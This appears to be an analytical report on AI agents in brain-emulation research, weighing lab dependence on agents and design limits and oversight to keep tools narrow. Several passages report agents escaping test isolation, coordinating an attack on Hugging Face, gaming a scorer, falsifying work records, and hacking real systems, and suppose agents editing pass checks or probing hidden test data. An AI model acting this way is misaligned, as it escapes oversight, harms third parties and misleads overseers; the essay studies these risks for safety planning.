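Emulation laboratories did not cause anyone to build the models they rent. If all 5,000 people in emulation and its neighbouring fields paid $200 a month for an agent, the suppliers would receive $12 million a year. That is at most about 0.01% of global spending on AI research and development, which is $100–200 billion a year by the memo's estimate. If every emulation laboratory cancelled, AI companies would almost certainly carry on as before.

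So emulation research does not create the danger, but it could contribute if an agent acted outside its task, if laboratories helped suppliers improve their models, or if the pipeline came to depend on general AI.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

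The agents seem to have focused less on stealing the answers than on learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Those that first looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, though the test's designers had not realised it was impossible. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Some also ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified some of what it did, always on a small scale.

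OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release, so a laboratory could not have rented it.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

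Anthropic revised that judgement in its second assessment, which added a fourth case and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they kept working on the task even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, researchers restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence that the systems were real became unambiguous.

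Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide their actions. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. When the company recreated the situation in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst earlier model.

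A neuroscience laboratory wouldn't ask its agents to attack anything, so these cases are weak evidence of how often its agents would break into other computers. But the conditions that led OpenAI's agents to cheat could easily occur in emulation research. Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to adjust synapse strengths until its fly model passes the giant-fibre test. No adjustment will work, because the connectome leaves out the necessary electrical synapse. A well-behaved agent would report this, but one that behaved like those in July might find the recordings held back for the final check and fit the model to them, or edit the script that determines whether the model has passed.

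The damage would be scientific, because the laboratory would lose its independent evidence of fidelity, perhaps for good. It might not find the problem in the agent's own record of its work either, since some agents in July falsified theirs. This is a serious risk for an emulation project, but very different from losing control of a powerful AI. Emulation research also did not contribute to the July attack.

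### What laboratories teach their suppliers

Suppliers can learn from how laboratories use their agents. Anthropic expects its work with the Allen Institute to provide "in-depth feedback from real scientific use", including failures that do not appear in more controlled settings. It also says its two neuroscience partnerships will inform how it develops Claude's abilities in the life sciences.

In principle, this feedback could make AI more capable in fields far beyond biology. In the fly-behaviour study, for example, coding agents often misread plots of their own results. If scientists reported such mistakes and the supplier trained its next model to avoid them, that model might also be better at checking its work in finance or software. An AI needs to be able to check its own work to operate unsupervised for long periods.

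Feedback can make models safer too. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly its models could behave in the 2026 cases, so user reports might help the company find such problems earlier. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect. Two large institutes that work closely with a supplier could plausibly make some difference, but a small emulation group with a few subscriptions probably makes almost none.

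Emulation research might also advance AI through its scientific results. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any project that nearly emulates a brain will first produce partial emulations, such as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers could use whatever parts of this work make their systems more capable. By this reasoning, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be harmful. Agents would increase this risk by speeding up the research.

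The memo's author expects a much smaller effect. The author puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at 3%, partly because few recent advances in AI owed much to the brain. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2%, or less than one day for each year until AGI.

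The essay accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. If that is right, the past is a poor guide to what would happen once emulation research began to succeed.

### How a laboratory could come to depend on agents

Dependence on AI models threatens the case for emulation more directly. Emulation is not an alternative to building such a model if nobody can finish an emulation without one, even though renting a model doesn't cause anyone to build it.

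No study of brain mapping and modelling has shown dependence on AI agents so far, but it could still develop if there were too much work for people to do. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the 2026 attacks, for example, they had more than a thousand extremely long records to examine and spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, although they knew the agents were often unreliable.

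Anthropic faced an even larger task when it widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search had also relied on agents and had missed the fourth case. So people may come to depend on agents before the agents are reliable.

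A laboratory is more likely to depend on agents when it has many problems and each is different. Suppose a fly model fails 2,000 of its 10,000 perturbation tests. One failure might come from a missing electrical synapse, another from a mislabelled cell and a third from a badly chosen pass mark. If one scientist needed a week to explain each failure, all 2,000 would take about 40 years, and the laboratory might see no practical alternative to agents. Brain mapping also involves an enormous amount of work, but narrow tools can do much of it because proofreading decisions resemble one another.

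A laboratory could also come to depend on its agents by accumulating software. Suppose that each year the agents write programs that would have taken people 20 person-years to write, and that maintaining a program for a year takes a tenth of the effort of writing it. The table shows how much maintenance the laboratory would have to take on if the agents disappeared.

| Years of using agents | Software written, in person-years | Upkeep needed each year |
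|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 person-years |
| 2 | 40 | 4 person-years |
| 5 | 100 | 10 person-years |

After one year, a team of four could maintain the software by hand. After two years, maintenance would take all of the team's time, and after five, the team would need six more people. The team would have become dependent on the agents without ever deciding to, even if every program were simple enough for a person to have written.

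### Emulation during a moratorium

Dependence would do the most damage during a global moratorium on further AI development, which is when the memo's author thinks emulation could matter most. The author argues that even a superintelligent AI would need roughly a year to produce the first human emulation, because researchers would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on a mouse, and preserve and scan a human brain. By then AI would do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than an emulated person. Emulations could therefore make a difference only if governments stopped AI development until the emulations were ready.

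The effect on a laboratory would depend on what the moratorium covered.

| What the moratorium stops | Research agents | Narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training more powerful general-purpose models | Existing agents remain available | Remain available |
| Training and running general-purpose models | Unavailable | Remain available |
| All advanced AI | Unavailable | New ones unavailable, and perhaps existing ones too |

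The memo's estimate of about a year fits only the mildest version of a moratorium, because it depends on very capable AI already doing the proofreading and designing the experiments. Under a stricter moratorium, people would have to do that work with narrow tools. If the moratorium covered all advanced AI, they might not be able to develop new segmentation networks.

A longer project would also be less likely to finish before the moratorium ended. The memo's author uses a simple model in which a moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts for T months is then about

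P = e^(−hT).

If the moratorium lasts one year on average, h is 1/12. The probability that it outlasts a one-year project is 37%, but for a ten-year project it is about 1 in 22,000. If the moratorium lasts ten years on average, these probabilities are 90% and 37%. An emulation project that loses its agents could therefore lose most of its chance of finishing in time.

Governments might exempt scientific laboratories, but that would mean keeping general-purpose models running. Laboratories that depended on agents would also have a strong reason to lobby for the exemption, and other industries could ask for the same treatment.

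### What would survive a halt

Much of the work that agents had already done would still be usable.

| What the agents produced | After a halt | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected connectome or cell labels | Remains usable | Nobody may know which entries a person has checked |
| Formula or trained narrow network | Keeps working | The network may need retraining for new kinds of tissue |
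| Ordinary analysis program | Keeps running for a time | Nobody on the staff may understand it |
| Program that consults a language model on every run | Stops working | The laboratory has to replace the model |
| Plan for a series of experiments | Remains, but nobody updates it | The agent may not have recorded its reasons |

People can use some of the best results so far without the AI that helped create them. The new formula for tuning curves fits on one line, and ERA's programs for predicting zebrafish activity don't need a language model once the search is over.

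The researcher in the fish example would be worse off. She would still have her lists of responsive neurons, but she had stopped checking how the agent defined a response. Without the agent, she could not process a new fish in the same way, and she might have to analyse all the old recordings again.

A laboratory could keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and the copy would still work if a supplier closed or withdrew its product. According to Defense One (2026), such models are generally only a few months behind the large companies' products. But running the copy would be illegal if the moratorium banned the use of general-purpose models.

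Copies like this would also make a moratorium harder to enforce, because if they made it easier for a laboratory to keep its agents, they would make it easier for everyone else too. Defense One quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who expects a model as capable as the one behind the Hugging Face attack to become widely available without safeguards.

### Doubts about the value of emulation

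The memo's author doubts that emulation would help much with AI risk even if laboratories avoided dependence, partly because emulations would be expensive to run. One human emulation might need about 20,000 of the H100 chips used for AI, which at $2 an hour each comes to $40,000 an hour. It would run at no more than about five times human speed, so the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give emulations at most about 20 years of working time instead of 4,000.

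The author also questions whether people could trust an emulation. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how a person learns and feels, so small mistakes in the rules for how synapses change could have similar effects and leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane". Researchers who wanted a guide to human values could more cheaply interview living people or study language models trained on human writing.

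In the memo's rough calculation, investing $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by about a week. The author then multiplies three numbers:

- a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that countries would agree on a moratorium;
- a 0.3% chance that the time saved would make the difference between finishing before the moratorium collapsed and finishing too late;
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if it did.

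The result is a reduction in risk of about three in a million, which the author considers probably too little to justify the money.

These numbers are guesses. The author estimated them with Claude's help and calls the calculation deliberately stylised. The 1%, for example, is the product of two 10% chances. If both were 30%, the benefit would be nine times as large. Cheaper chips would make emulations cheaper to run, but they would make AI cheaper too, so emulations might still be unable to compete.

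Supporters can reply that an emulated person could be valuable without being a cheap worker. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true human emulation could improve its own intelligence and help prevent a catastrophe. The essay accepts that goal but opposes most emulation research because it expects projects to stall partway. An upload would also presumably think more like a human than an AI trained from scratch would, which could make it safer, even if it was slower and more expensive. Faster brain research could also help medicine, whatever happens with AI.

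The memo's calculation may also undervalue preparation for a strict moratorium. Its author assumes that AGI would quickly redo or surpass most earlier research. By this estimate, if AGI was ten years away, all the field's work until then would save only two months. But if a moratorium banned the use of general-purpose models, AGI could not redo that work. A good connectome or a reliable segmentation network could then save years, as long as people could use it without the agents that helped make it.

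## What limits could a laboratory set to keep its tools narrow?

A laboratory that wants its work to remain usable without agents has to restrict the agents while it still has them. The table lists six limits that could help and shows which of the five dimensions each one constrains: breadth, choice of the next step, time unattended, reach and objective.

| Limit | What it constrains | What it leaves open |
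|---|---|---|
| Specialised models in place of general ones | Breadth | How long a tool runs and what it can change |
| A fixed output format for each stage | Choice of the next step | Whether the output is correct |
| Restricted access to networks and instruments | Reach | What an agent does with the data it has |
| Human approval between stages | Time unattended, choice of the next stage | Choices within a stage |
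| Agent-written software that people inspect and freeze | Choice of the next step and time unattended, once the program is in use | Choices the agent made while writing it |
| Testers separate from builders, with hidden data | Objective, because builders can't redefine success; reach, because their agents can't read the test | How the builders work |

No limit covers all five dimensions, so a laboratory would need several.

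### Specialised models and fixed outputs

Using a specialised model is the strictest limit on breadth, because nobody can redirect it with a new instruction. Autoproof's network can score a proposed join between two pieces of a neuron, but it can't write a program or search the internet. The drawback is mostly the preparation, since staff have to define the task, collect labelled examples and train another model if the task changes. Zhou and colleagues note that early scientific agents were similarly inflexible, handling well-defined problems but not unforeseen ones.

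Developers can save some of this effort by distilling a specialist from a general-purpose model, which means training a small model to reproduce the large one's answers on a single task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option for narrow agents. The small model is a narrow tool, but somebody must first build the general model, and the small one may copy its mistakes. The limit can also fail if a laboratory puts a general agent in charge of its specialised models, as in NS-Copilot.

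A laboratory could restrict a tool's output to a fixed set of values, such as "join", "don't join" or "ask a person". An ordinary program would reject any other output and determine what happens next. The laboratory could then use a general-purpose model for one question without giving the model control over the work.

A fixed output format slows the laboratory down when something unexpected happens. If a tool can output only "join" or "don't join", it can't report that the image is out of focus. Staff have to notice the problem themselves, add a new option and update every program that reads the output.

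The format can also become too loose. If an engineer adds a free-text "comments" field and a language model at the next stage acts on the comments, the first model can influence the second, although the format still looks fixed. Even a strict format doesn't ensure that an answer is true, as NeuroAgent's file checks illustrate.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed organising even very advanced AI as a collection of bounded services instead of a single general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished.

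Drexler separates developing a service from using it. Development may need enormous data and computing power, but the finished service doesn't need the ability to develop anything. It also stays the same while people use it, so developers can test it thoroughly beforehand. They can control what information it receives, how large it is and whether it remembers earlier tasks. These controls work even if nobody understands the service's internal calculations, because it can't pass on information it never had.

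Drexler applies the idea to medical research, arguing that nobody needs to give one system the whole task of curing cancer. He is replying to other writers' worry that a superintelligent agent given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Separate systems could instead model cells, develop techniques and assess competing proposals, while people oversee spending and experiments on living subjects. A laboratory could divide emulation in the same way, without telling any system to "emulate this brain".

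People would also continue to make the strategic decisions. Drexler argues that a system capable of making excellent decisions can offer people excellent options instead. People may have to hand over control of missile defence because it requires fast decisions, but they usually have time to choose between long-term plans. This is a good answer to Branwen's argument about speed for decisions such as which experiment to run next, but it doesn't help with the thousands of small choices in an analysis.

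The main objection is that AI has developed differently. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's 2019 report, argues that he neglected foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents now run. Its author still agrees with much of the report, but read it as describing a world in which developers train a model from scratch for each task.

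A supplier can train one general-purpose model and sell it for thousands of tasks, so each customer pays little for the skills they don't need. This weakens Drexler's argument that efficiency will keep services narrow. He expected developers who optimise a system for one task to leave out costly skills that the task doesn't require.

Drexler's 2019 report contains a partial reply, since it never required a service to know little. A translation system could use a deep knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate. By this reasoning, a general-purpose model with a fixed output format can provide a service. But its narrowness then depends on the harness, which an engineer might change in an afternoon. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His proposal is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide the work than for ensuring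 that the division lasts.

### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Bengio and colleagues propose a different way to use a very knowledgeable system without letting it act. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data. An inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true, and it would output only probabilities.

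The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to theories that are simple. One way to write the weight of a theory T, given data D, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L),

where P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true and L is the theory's length in bits. The system then averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D).

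Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the answer.

Suppose two theories explain a neuron's activity equally well and are equally simple. One assumes strong synapses and a low gain, and the other assumes weak synapses and a high gain. The low-gain theory gives a 10% probability that a small injected current will make the neuron fire rapidly, and the high-gain theory gives 90%. A Scientist AI would average the two predictions and give a probability of 50%, whereas an ordinary network might settle on one theory and make a confident prediction. Because the theories disagree, researchers can test them by injecting the current. If the neuron fires rapidly, the probability of the high-gain theory rises from 50% to 90%.

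Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three properties to pose the dangers they fear: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They designed the Scientist AI to have no goals and almost no ability to act. If they are right, a laboratory could use the Scientist AI without bringing back the danger that emulation was meant to avoid, although the laboratory would still be using general AI.

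They acknowledge the important objection that a user could turn the system into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out each answer, and enter the results as new data. This would replace "summarise" with "execute" in Karnofsky's description of a tool, which would make the system an agent by his definition.

In reply, they propose a guardrail: another copy of the system would estimate the probability that a question or answer will cause harm, and withhold the answer if that probability is too high. They accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for regulation and international treaties.

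The guardrail might stop somebody from designing a weapon, but it would do little about drift in a neuroscience laboratory, because an agent that changes the definition of a neural "response" doesn't cause the kind of harm a guardrail is designed to block. The full system was still a research plan in 2025. Researchers had tried its inference methods on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues planned to build the guardrail in the short term by fine-tuning an existing frontier model.

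### Limits on access and on code

A laboratory can limit what its existing agents can access and do. Each agent could have its own computer account, with permission to read one folder of recordings, write to another and run a few approved programs. It would have no internet connection and no way to send commands to a microscope. The laboratory could also keep the final test data on a computer the agent cannot reach, so that the agent could not fit a model to them.

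Blocking internet access slows work because agents often need to look up documentation or install software, which staff would have to find and copy across. The block can also fail without anyone noticing, as when a configuration error left Anthropic's models online. A laboratory should therefore test it, for example by trying to open an outside website from the agent's account.

An agent that writes its own code is harder to contain. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control people give up:

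1. The model produces an output that has no effect on the program's course.
2. The model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which functions to run, in what order and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

At level 4, people still decide which functions exist, so they can leave out any that would contact a third party. At level 5, the agent may create a security breach its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues therefore oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer systems that leave people some control.

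Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that AGI would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI. They base their argument on a review of research, products, surveys and news reports, not on measured rates of harm, so they give good reasons for caution but can't show how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

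Banning agents from writing and running code would remove one of their most useful abilities. Mitchell and colleagues' definition allows a compromise, because an agent can write and test code within constraints that people have set. Another person can then decide whether to use the program on real data.

Some developers of AI scientists also prioritise safeguards over autonomy. Li and colleagues criticise earlier systems for being designed mainly to maximise performance and autonomy, and they gave BrainPilot an inspectable record and an Auditor. They cite evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone only if the collaboration is carefully designed, so just adding a person who clicks "approve" may achieve very little.

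### When approval becomes a formality

A laboratory could require human approval between stages, so that an agent stops after each one and waits for a named person to accept the result. Waiting can take much longer than the work. If an agent needs an hour for each of five stages and the approver checks results once a day, the job takes about five days instead of five hours.

The more serious problem is the approver's capacity. Suppose agents produce n results a week, a proper check takes t hours, and the approver has H hours. The share she can check properly is

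H / (n · t).

Suppose agents produce 300 analyses and a reviewer has ten hours to check them. If each check takes half an hour, she can check 20, or one in 15. If the laboratory requires her to approve all 300, she has two minutes for each. In that time she could see whether a plot looks odd, but not find out which trials the agents discarded. She would be signing every result even though the agents had in effect made the decisions.

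Even a diligent scientist couldn't carefully check 300 analyses a week. The laboratory could limit its agents to 20 a week, but it would give up most of their speed. Or it could have her check 20 of the 300 at random and reject the whole batch if she finds a serious error. If 15 of the 300 are flawed, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That is much better than skimming all 300 if the errors are hard to spot quickly, but she would still accept a flawed batch about one time in three.

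Drexler suggests using AI models to predict what people would disapprove of and direct people's limited attention to it. This could help catch familiar mistakes, but a new kind of mistake might not resemble anything in a model's training data, so the approver should still check some results at random.

An approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. If the approver sees only the agent's summary, she has nothing to compare it with, however much time she has.

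### Freezing the software

People can check far more if they approve a program once instead of approving each result. An agent writes the program, then staff inspect it, test it and lock that version, which from then on runs without the agent. This follows Drexler's separation of development from use.

A frozen program would have solved much of the problem in the fish example, because it would have applied the same definition of a "response" to every fish. If a noisy recording yielded almost no responsive neurons, the program would report that and stop. The researcher could then exclude the recording, or approve a new definition and reanalyse all the fish with it.

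Staff should test the program on artificial recordings with known answers as well as read its code, because human reviewers overlook errors too, as they did in the fly-behaviour study. For example, if staff add responses to 100 of 1,000 simulated neurons, they can count how many of the 100 the program finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

Inspection may take weeks, and every later change requires a new inspection. Under pressure, staff might let an agent make repairs they consider small without inspection, which would give the agent control of the tool again. A program that calls a language model each time it runs is not really frozen either, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

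A program can also start giving wrong results even if nobody changes it. Suppose it looks for a response in the ten images after each flash. If a new microscope takes images twice as fast, ten images cover only half as much time, and the program will miss slow responses. Staff therefore need to record the conditions under which they tested the program and repeat the tests when those conditions change.

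### Keeping the test away from the builders

An inspected program can still produce a poor model of the brain. Separate testers guard against this by keeping some data hidden from the builders and their agents. The builders submit a finished model, and the testers run it on that data. Some benchmarks for research agents already work this way. Li and colleagues mention NatureBench, which has 90 tasks based on published papers and hides its test sets.

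The builders cannot use the hidden data and have to wait for results. They may also learn the answers without seeing the data. Suppose the test has ten yes-or-no questions and the testers report how many answers were correct. The builders submit a set of guesses, then change one answer at a time. If the score rises, the new answer is right; otherwise, the old one was. After 11 submissions they know all ten answers. An agent could do this in minutes, so testers should limit the number of submissions and reveal as little as they can about each result.

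Testers and builders may also share blind spots, especially if they use the same general-purpose model to write their software. Drexler considers diversity essential for independent checks. Testers of an emulation could use a different model or write the most important tests by hand. They would also have to keep adding tests, because a fixed set can't establish fidelity.

### One design from end to end

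Suppose a laboratory wants to emulate a particular zebrafish larva. It plans to combine the limits as follows.

Before preservation, an outside group runs 60 tests on the living fish, showing it new visual patterns and silencing selected neurons, and keeps the results on its own computers.

For proofreading, a laboratory could train a classifier on human decisions and then freeze it. A fixed program would accept the highest-scoring joins between fragments and send doubtful ones to people. Huang and colleagues estimate that a person can link about 200 fragments a day by hand. If the program accepted 200,000 joins, as Autoproof did, one person working at that rate would need 1,000 working days to check them all, but only ten to check a random sample of 2,000.

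If 60 of the 2,000 are wrong, the overall error rate is probably between 2.3% and 3.8%. But the overall rate can be acceptable even when one region is badly reconstructed. For example, if one region contains 10,000 of the joins and 20% of them are wrong, the overall rate is still only 3% when the rate elsewhere is 2.1%. The laboratory should therefore check a sample from each region.

Huang and colleagues expect to retrain Autoproof repeatedly as people make more decisions, which a permanent freeze would prevent. The laboratory can retrain its classifier between batches, as long as each new version passes the same tests before use. It also labels every join with the version that made it and whether a person has checked it. If a version later proves faulty, staff can find and undo its joins.

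For data analysis, a laboratory could give a coding agent only a few recordings, some neurons that people have labelled, and a written definition of a response. The agent would write the analysis program without an internet connection. Staff would then inspect the program, test it on recordings the agent has not seen, and freeze it before using it to analyse all the recordings.

**Experiments.** Researchers experiment on other fish to set parameters that are similar in all larvae. A program ranks 100 possible experiments by how much the rival models' predictions differ. People choose eight from anywhere on the list and pick two more at random from those ranked lowest. If the random experiments are regularly informative, the program is ranking some useful experiments too low.

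To validate its frozen model, the laboratory sends it to the outside group, which runs 20 of the 60 hidden tests. If the model fails, the group explains the failures to the builders. Those 20 tests are then no longer hidden, so the group tests the next version on another 20. The laboratory gets three attempts before it runs out of independent data from this fish.

These checks would preserve much of the time saved. In the earlier example of a seven-year project, making the analysis ten times faster saved 1.8 years. If inspecting the code added three months and outside validation added six, the project would still finish about a year sooner than without the tool.

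The design uses a general-purpose model only to write the analysis program, which a person could have written more slowly. This limit would be hardest to keep after a failed validation. If the brain model failed 15 of the 20 tests for 15 different reasons, no classifier could find the causes, and the builders might want an agent to investigate. They could let the agent propose explanations but decide themselves which to test. That is manageable with 15 failures, but with 2,000 the builders would be in the same position as the approver with two minutes for each analysis, and nothing in the design would stop them from accepting whatever the agent proposed.

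## Would such limits hold, and who could enforce them?

A laboratory that sets its own limits can drop them without breaking anyone else's rules. No emulation laboratory appears to have published such limits, so there is no documented case of one abandoning them. The reasons to expect limits to weaken come mainly from the pressures on emulation projects and partly from other uses of AI.

### Why a laboratory might drop a limit it endorsed

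An agent saved the earlier seven-year project about a year, even after counting nine months of code inspection and outside validation. But the laboratory's staff will probably compare themselves with a rival that also uses agents. If the rival skips both checks, it publishes nine months earlier. Its model may be worse, but the errors may stay hidden for years after everyone has seen that it published first.

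Exceptions are a slower threat to such limits. A laboratory might let an agent repair a frozen analysis program without inspection when it crashes the night before a deadline. If staff make 50 changes a year and waive inspection for one in ten, five go unchecked each year. Each unchecked change stays in the program and can affect every later result, so after the first exception the laboratory is no longer using the program it approved. The laboratory could have the program return to its last inspected version after a week unless somebody has checked the repair.

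A limit can also become impossible to follow. Suppose five people know how to analyse a recording by hand, one leaves each year, and newcomers learn only to work with the agent. After five years nobody can properly carry out the human check that the rules require, and dropping the check may seem sensible. The laboratory could prevent this by having every newcomer analyse a few recordings by hand, which would also provide new examples for testing its software.

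Finally, a supplier may turn a narrow tool into an agent. A company that sells a program for picking out neurons in recordings could add an assistant that adjusts the settings, make it the default, and later stop supporting the old version. The laboratory would then be using an agent without having chosen one. The laboratory has some protection if it has the source code and can run the old program on its own computers, but it would have to maintain the program itself.

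The closest measured evidence that such limits erode is the shift among experienced Claude Code users towards automatic approval. But those users had not promised to check every action, so the trend doesn't show how often scientists abandon a limit they believe in.

Scientists have also restricted their own research before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But Asilomar is only weak evidence that limits on agents would last, because biologists could easily imagine what an escaped pathogen would do, while a neuroscientist who lets an agent repair a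 script sees no comparable danger.

### What outsiders could see and require

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Plans, budgets and progress reports | Outside validation before the final payment | Daily use of agents; privately funded work |
| Journal | The manuscript, and any code and records it asks for | Disclosure of agents' decisions; a rerun without the agent | Work that nobody submits |
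| Model supplier | Requests sent to its own servers | Locked instructions, tools and session lengths | Other suppliers' models and downloaded copies |
| Government | Large computing facilities and registered products | Licences, liability and caps on computing | Small-scale use inside a laboratory |

Funders can act earliest, because they set terms before the work begins. A funder could pay an outside group to test the living animal, and hold back part of the grant until that group has tested the finished model. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on agents, since the funder would not have to monitor the researchers as they work. The field has so few people that a handful of funders could have a large influence. But some, like the Amaranth Foundation, want more capable AI neuroscientists and may see little reason to restrict them.

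Funders could start with the European Commission's guidelines on using generative AI in research, which cover accountability, transparency and responsibility. *Updated guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (civil.today, 2026) reports that the Commission has revised them. They are recommendations, so a funder that wanted to enforce them would have to write them into its grants.

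Journals see the work only when it is finished. They could ask which decisions an agent made, which version of the model made them, and which results a person checked. They could also ask how many candidate models the agent tried, because a perfect score on ten questions means much less after 1,000 attempts.

A complete record of the agent's actions would be too long for reviewers to read. It would be more practical to require that the final program reproduce the published results from the raw data with the agent switched off. Passing this test would show that the laboratory no longer needs the agent, but not that the agent chose a sound method.

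Suppliers can monitor daily use most easily. If a laboratory buys access to a model for single yes-or-no questions and then starts sending it whole folders of recordings, the supplier can tell. The supplier could also offer an account that requires two people, one from outside the project, to sign off on any change to the model's instructions or tools. But suppliers earn money when customers use their models more, so they have little reason to enforce a limit that the customer no longer wants. A researcher could also avoid the sign-off requirement by using a personal subscription.

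### Three proposals that would restrict general AI

Governments could make the limits compulsory, but the main proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. None was written for brain research, and they differ on which AI to restrict.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes in Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that legal liability depend on an AI system's capability, autonomy and generality. He considers AI most dangerous when all three are high. Anyone who created or operated such a system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. A system that lacked one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability, which depends on fault.

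Aguirre would also limit any AI to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations of a computer) in total to produce its outputs, and to a speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. He would enforce these caps partly through the chips, which can stop working until an authority renews their permission.

Under this proposal, a segmentation network and a robot scientist like Adam would both count as narrow. A coding agent is general and fairly capable, so its treatment would depend on how much autonomy regulators thought it had. If they put it in the most dangerous class, a laboratory that operated it could share the liability.

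The language model that answers one question about each proposed correction is a harder case. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would remain largely unable to act after modest modification. A new harness is a modest modification, so restricting the model through its harness would probably not make it passive by this definition.

His proposal is more favorable to the pipeline as a whole. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he recommends combining AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor, as long as no component comes close to AGI. People would still make the key decisions. Any autonomous part would need a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A laboratory can estimate this probability for a classifier's joins by checking a random sample. The estimate would be much harder to make for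 an agent that writes and runs new code, because the code may do something that no earlier sample contained.

*A Narrow Path* is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build the institutions to control AI. starship006 (2024), a critic of the plan, lists its four conditions:

- no AIs that improve AIs;
- no AIs that can break out of their environment;
- no unbounded AIs;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that AI cannot become superhuman at general tasks.

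Taken literally, the first condition could affect emulation research even where people keep agents under control. A coding agent that retrains a proofreading network is an AI improving an AI, even though the network only gets better at recognising neurons. The laboratory could comply by having people write the training program. The second condition would be harder to meet with a rented agent, since OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment in July 2026. starship006 objects that the conditions would be fairly burdensome to satisfy and the necessary measures unpopular.

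### Where MIRI's draft agreement would put emulation

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft is the most detailed of the three. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10^23.

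Narrow tools would usually fall well below these thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the amount that requires approval. The video model that predicts zebrafish activity took 36 hours to train on 16 processors. Even if each processor were as fast as an H100, training would have used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. The coalition could also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology.

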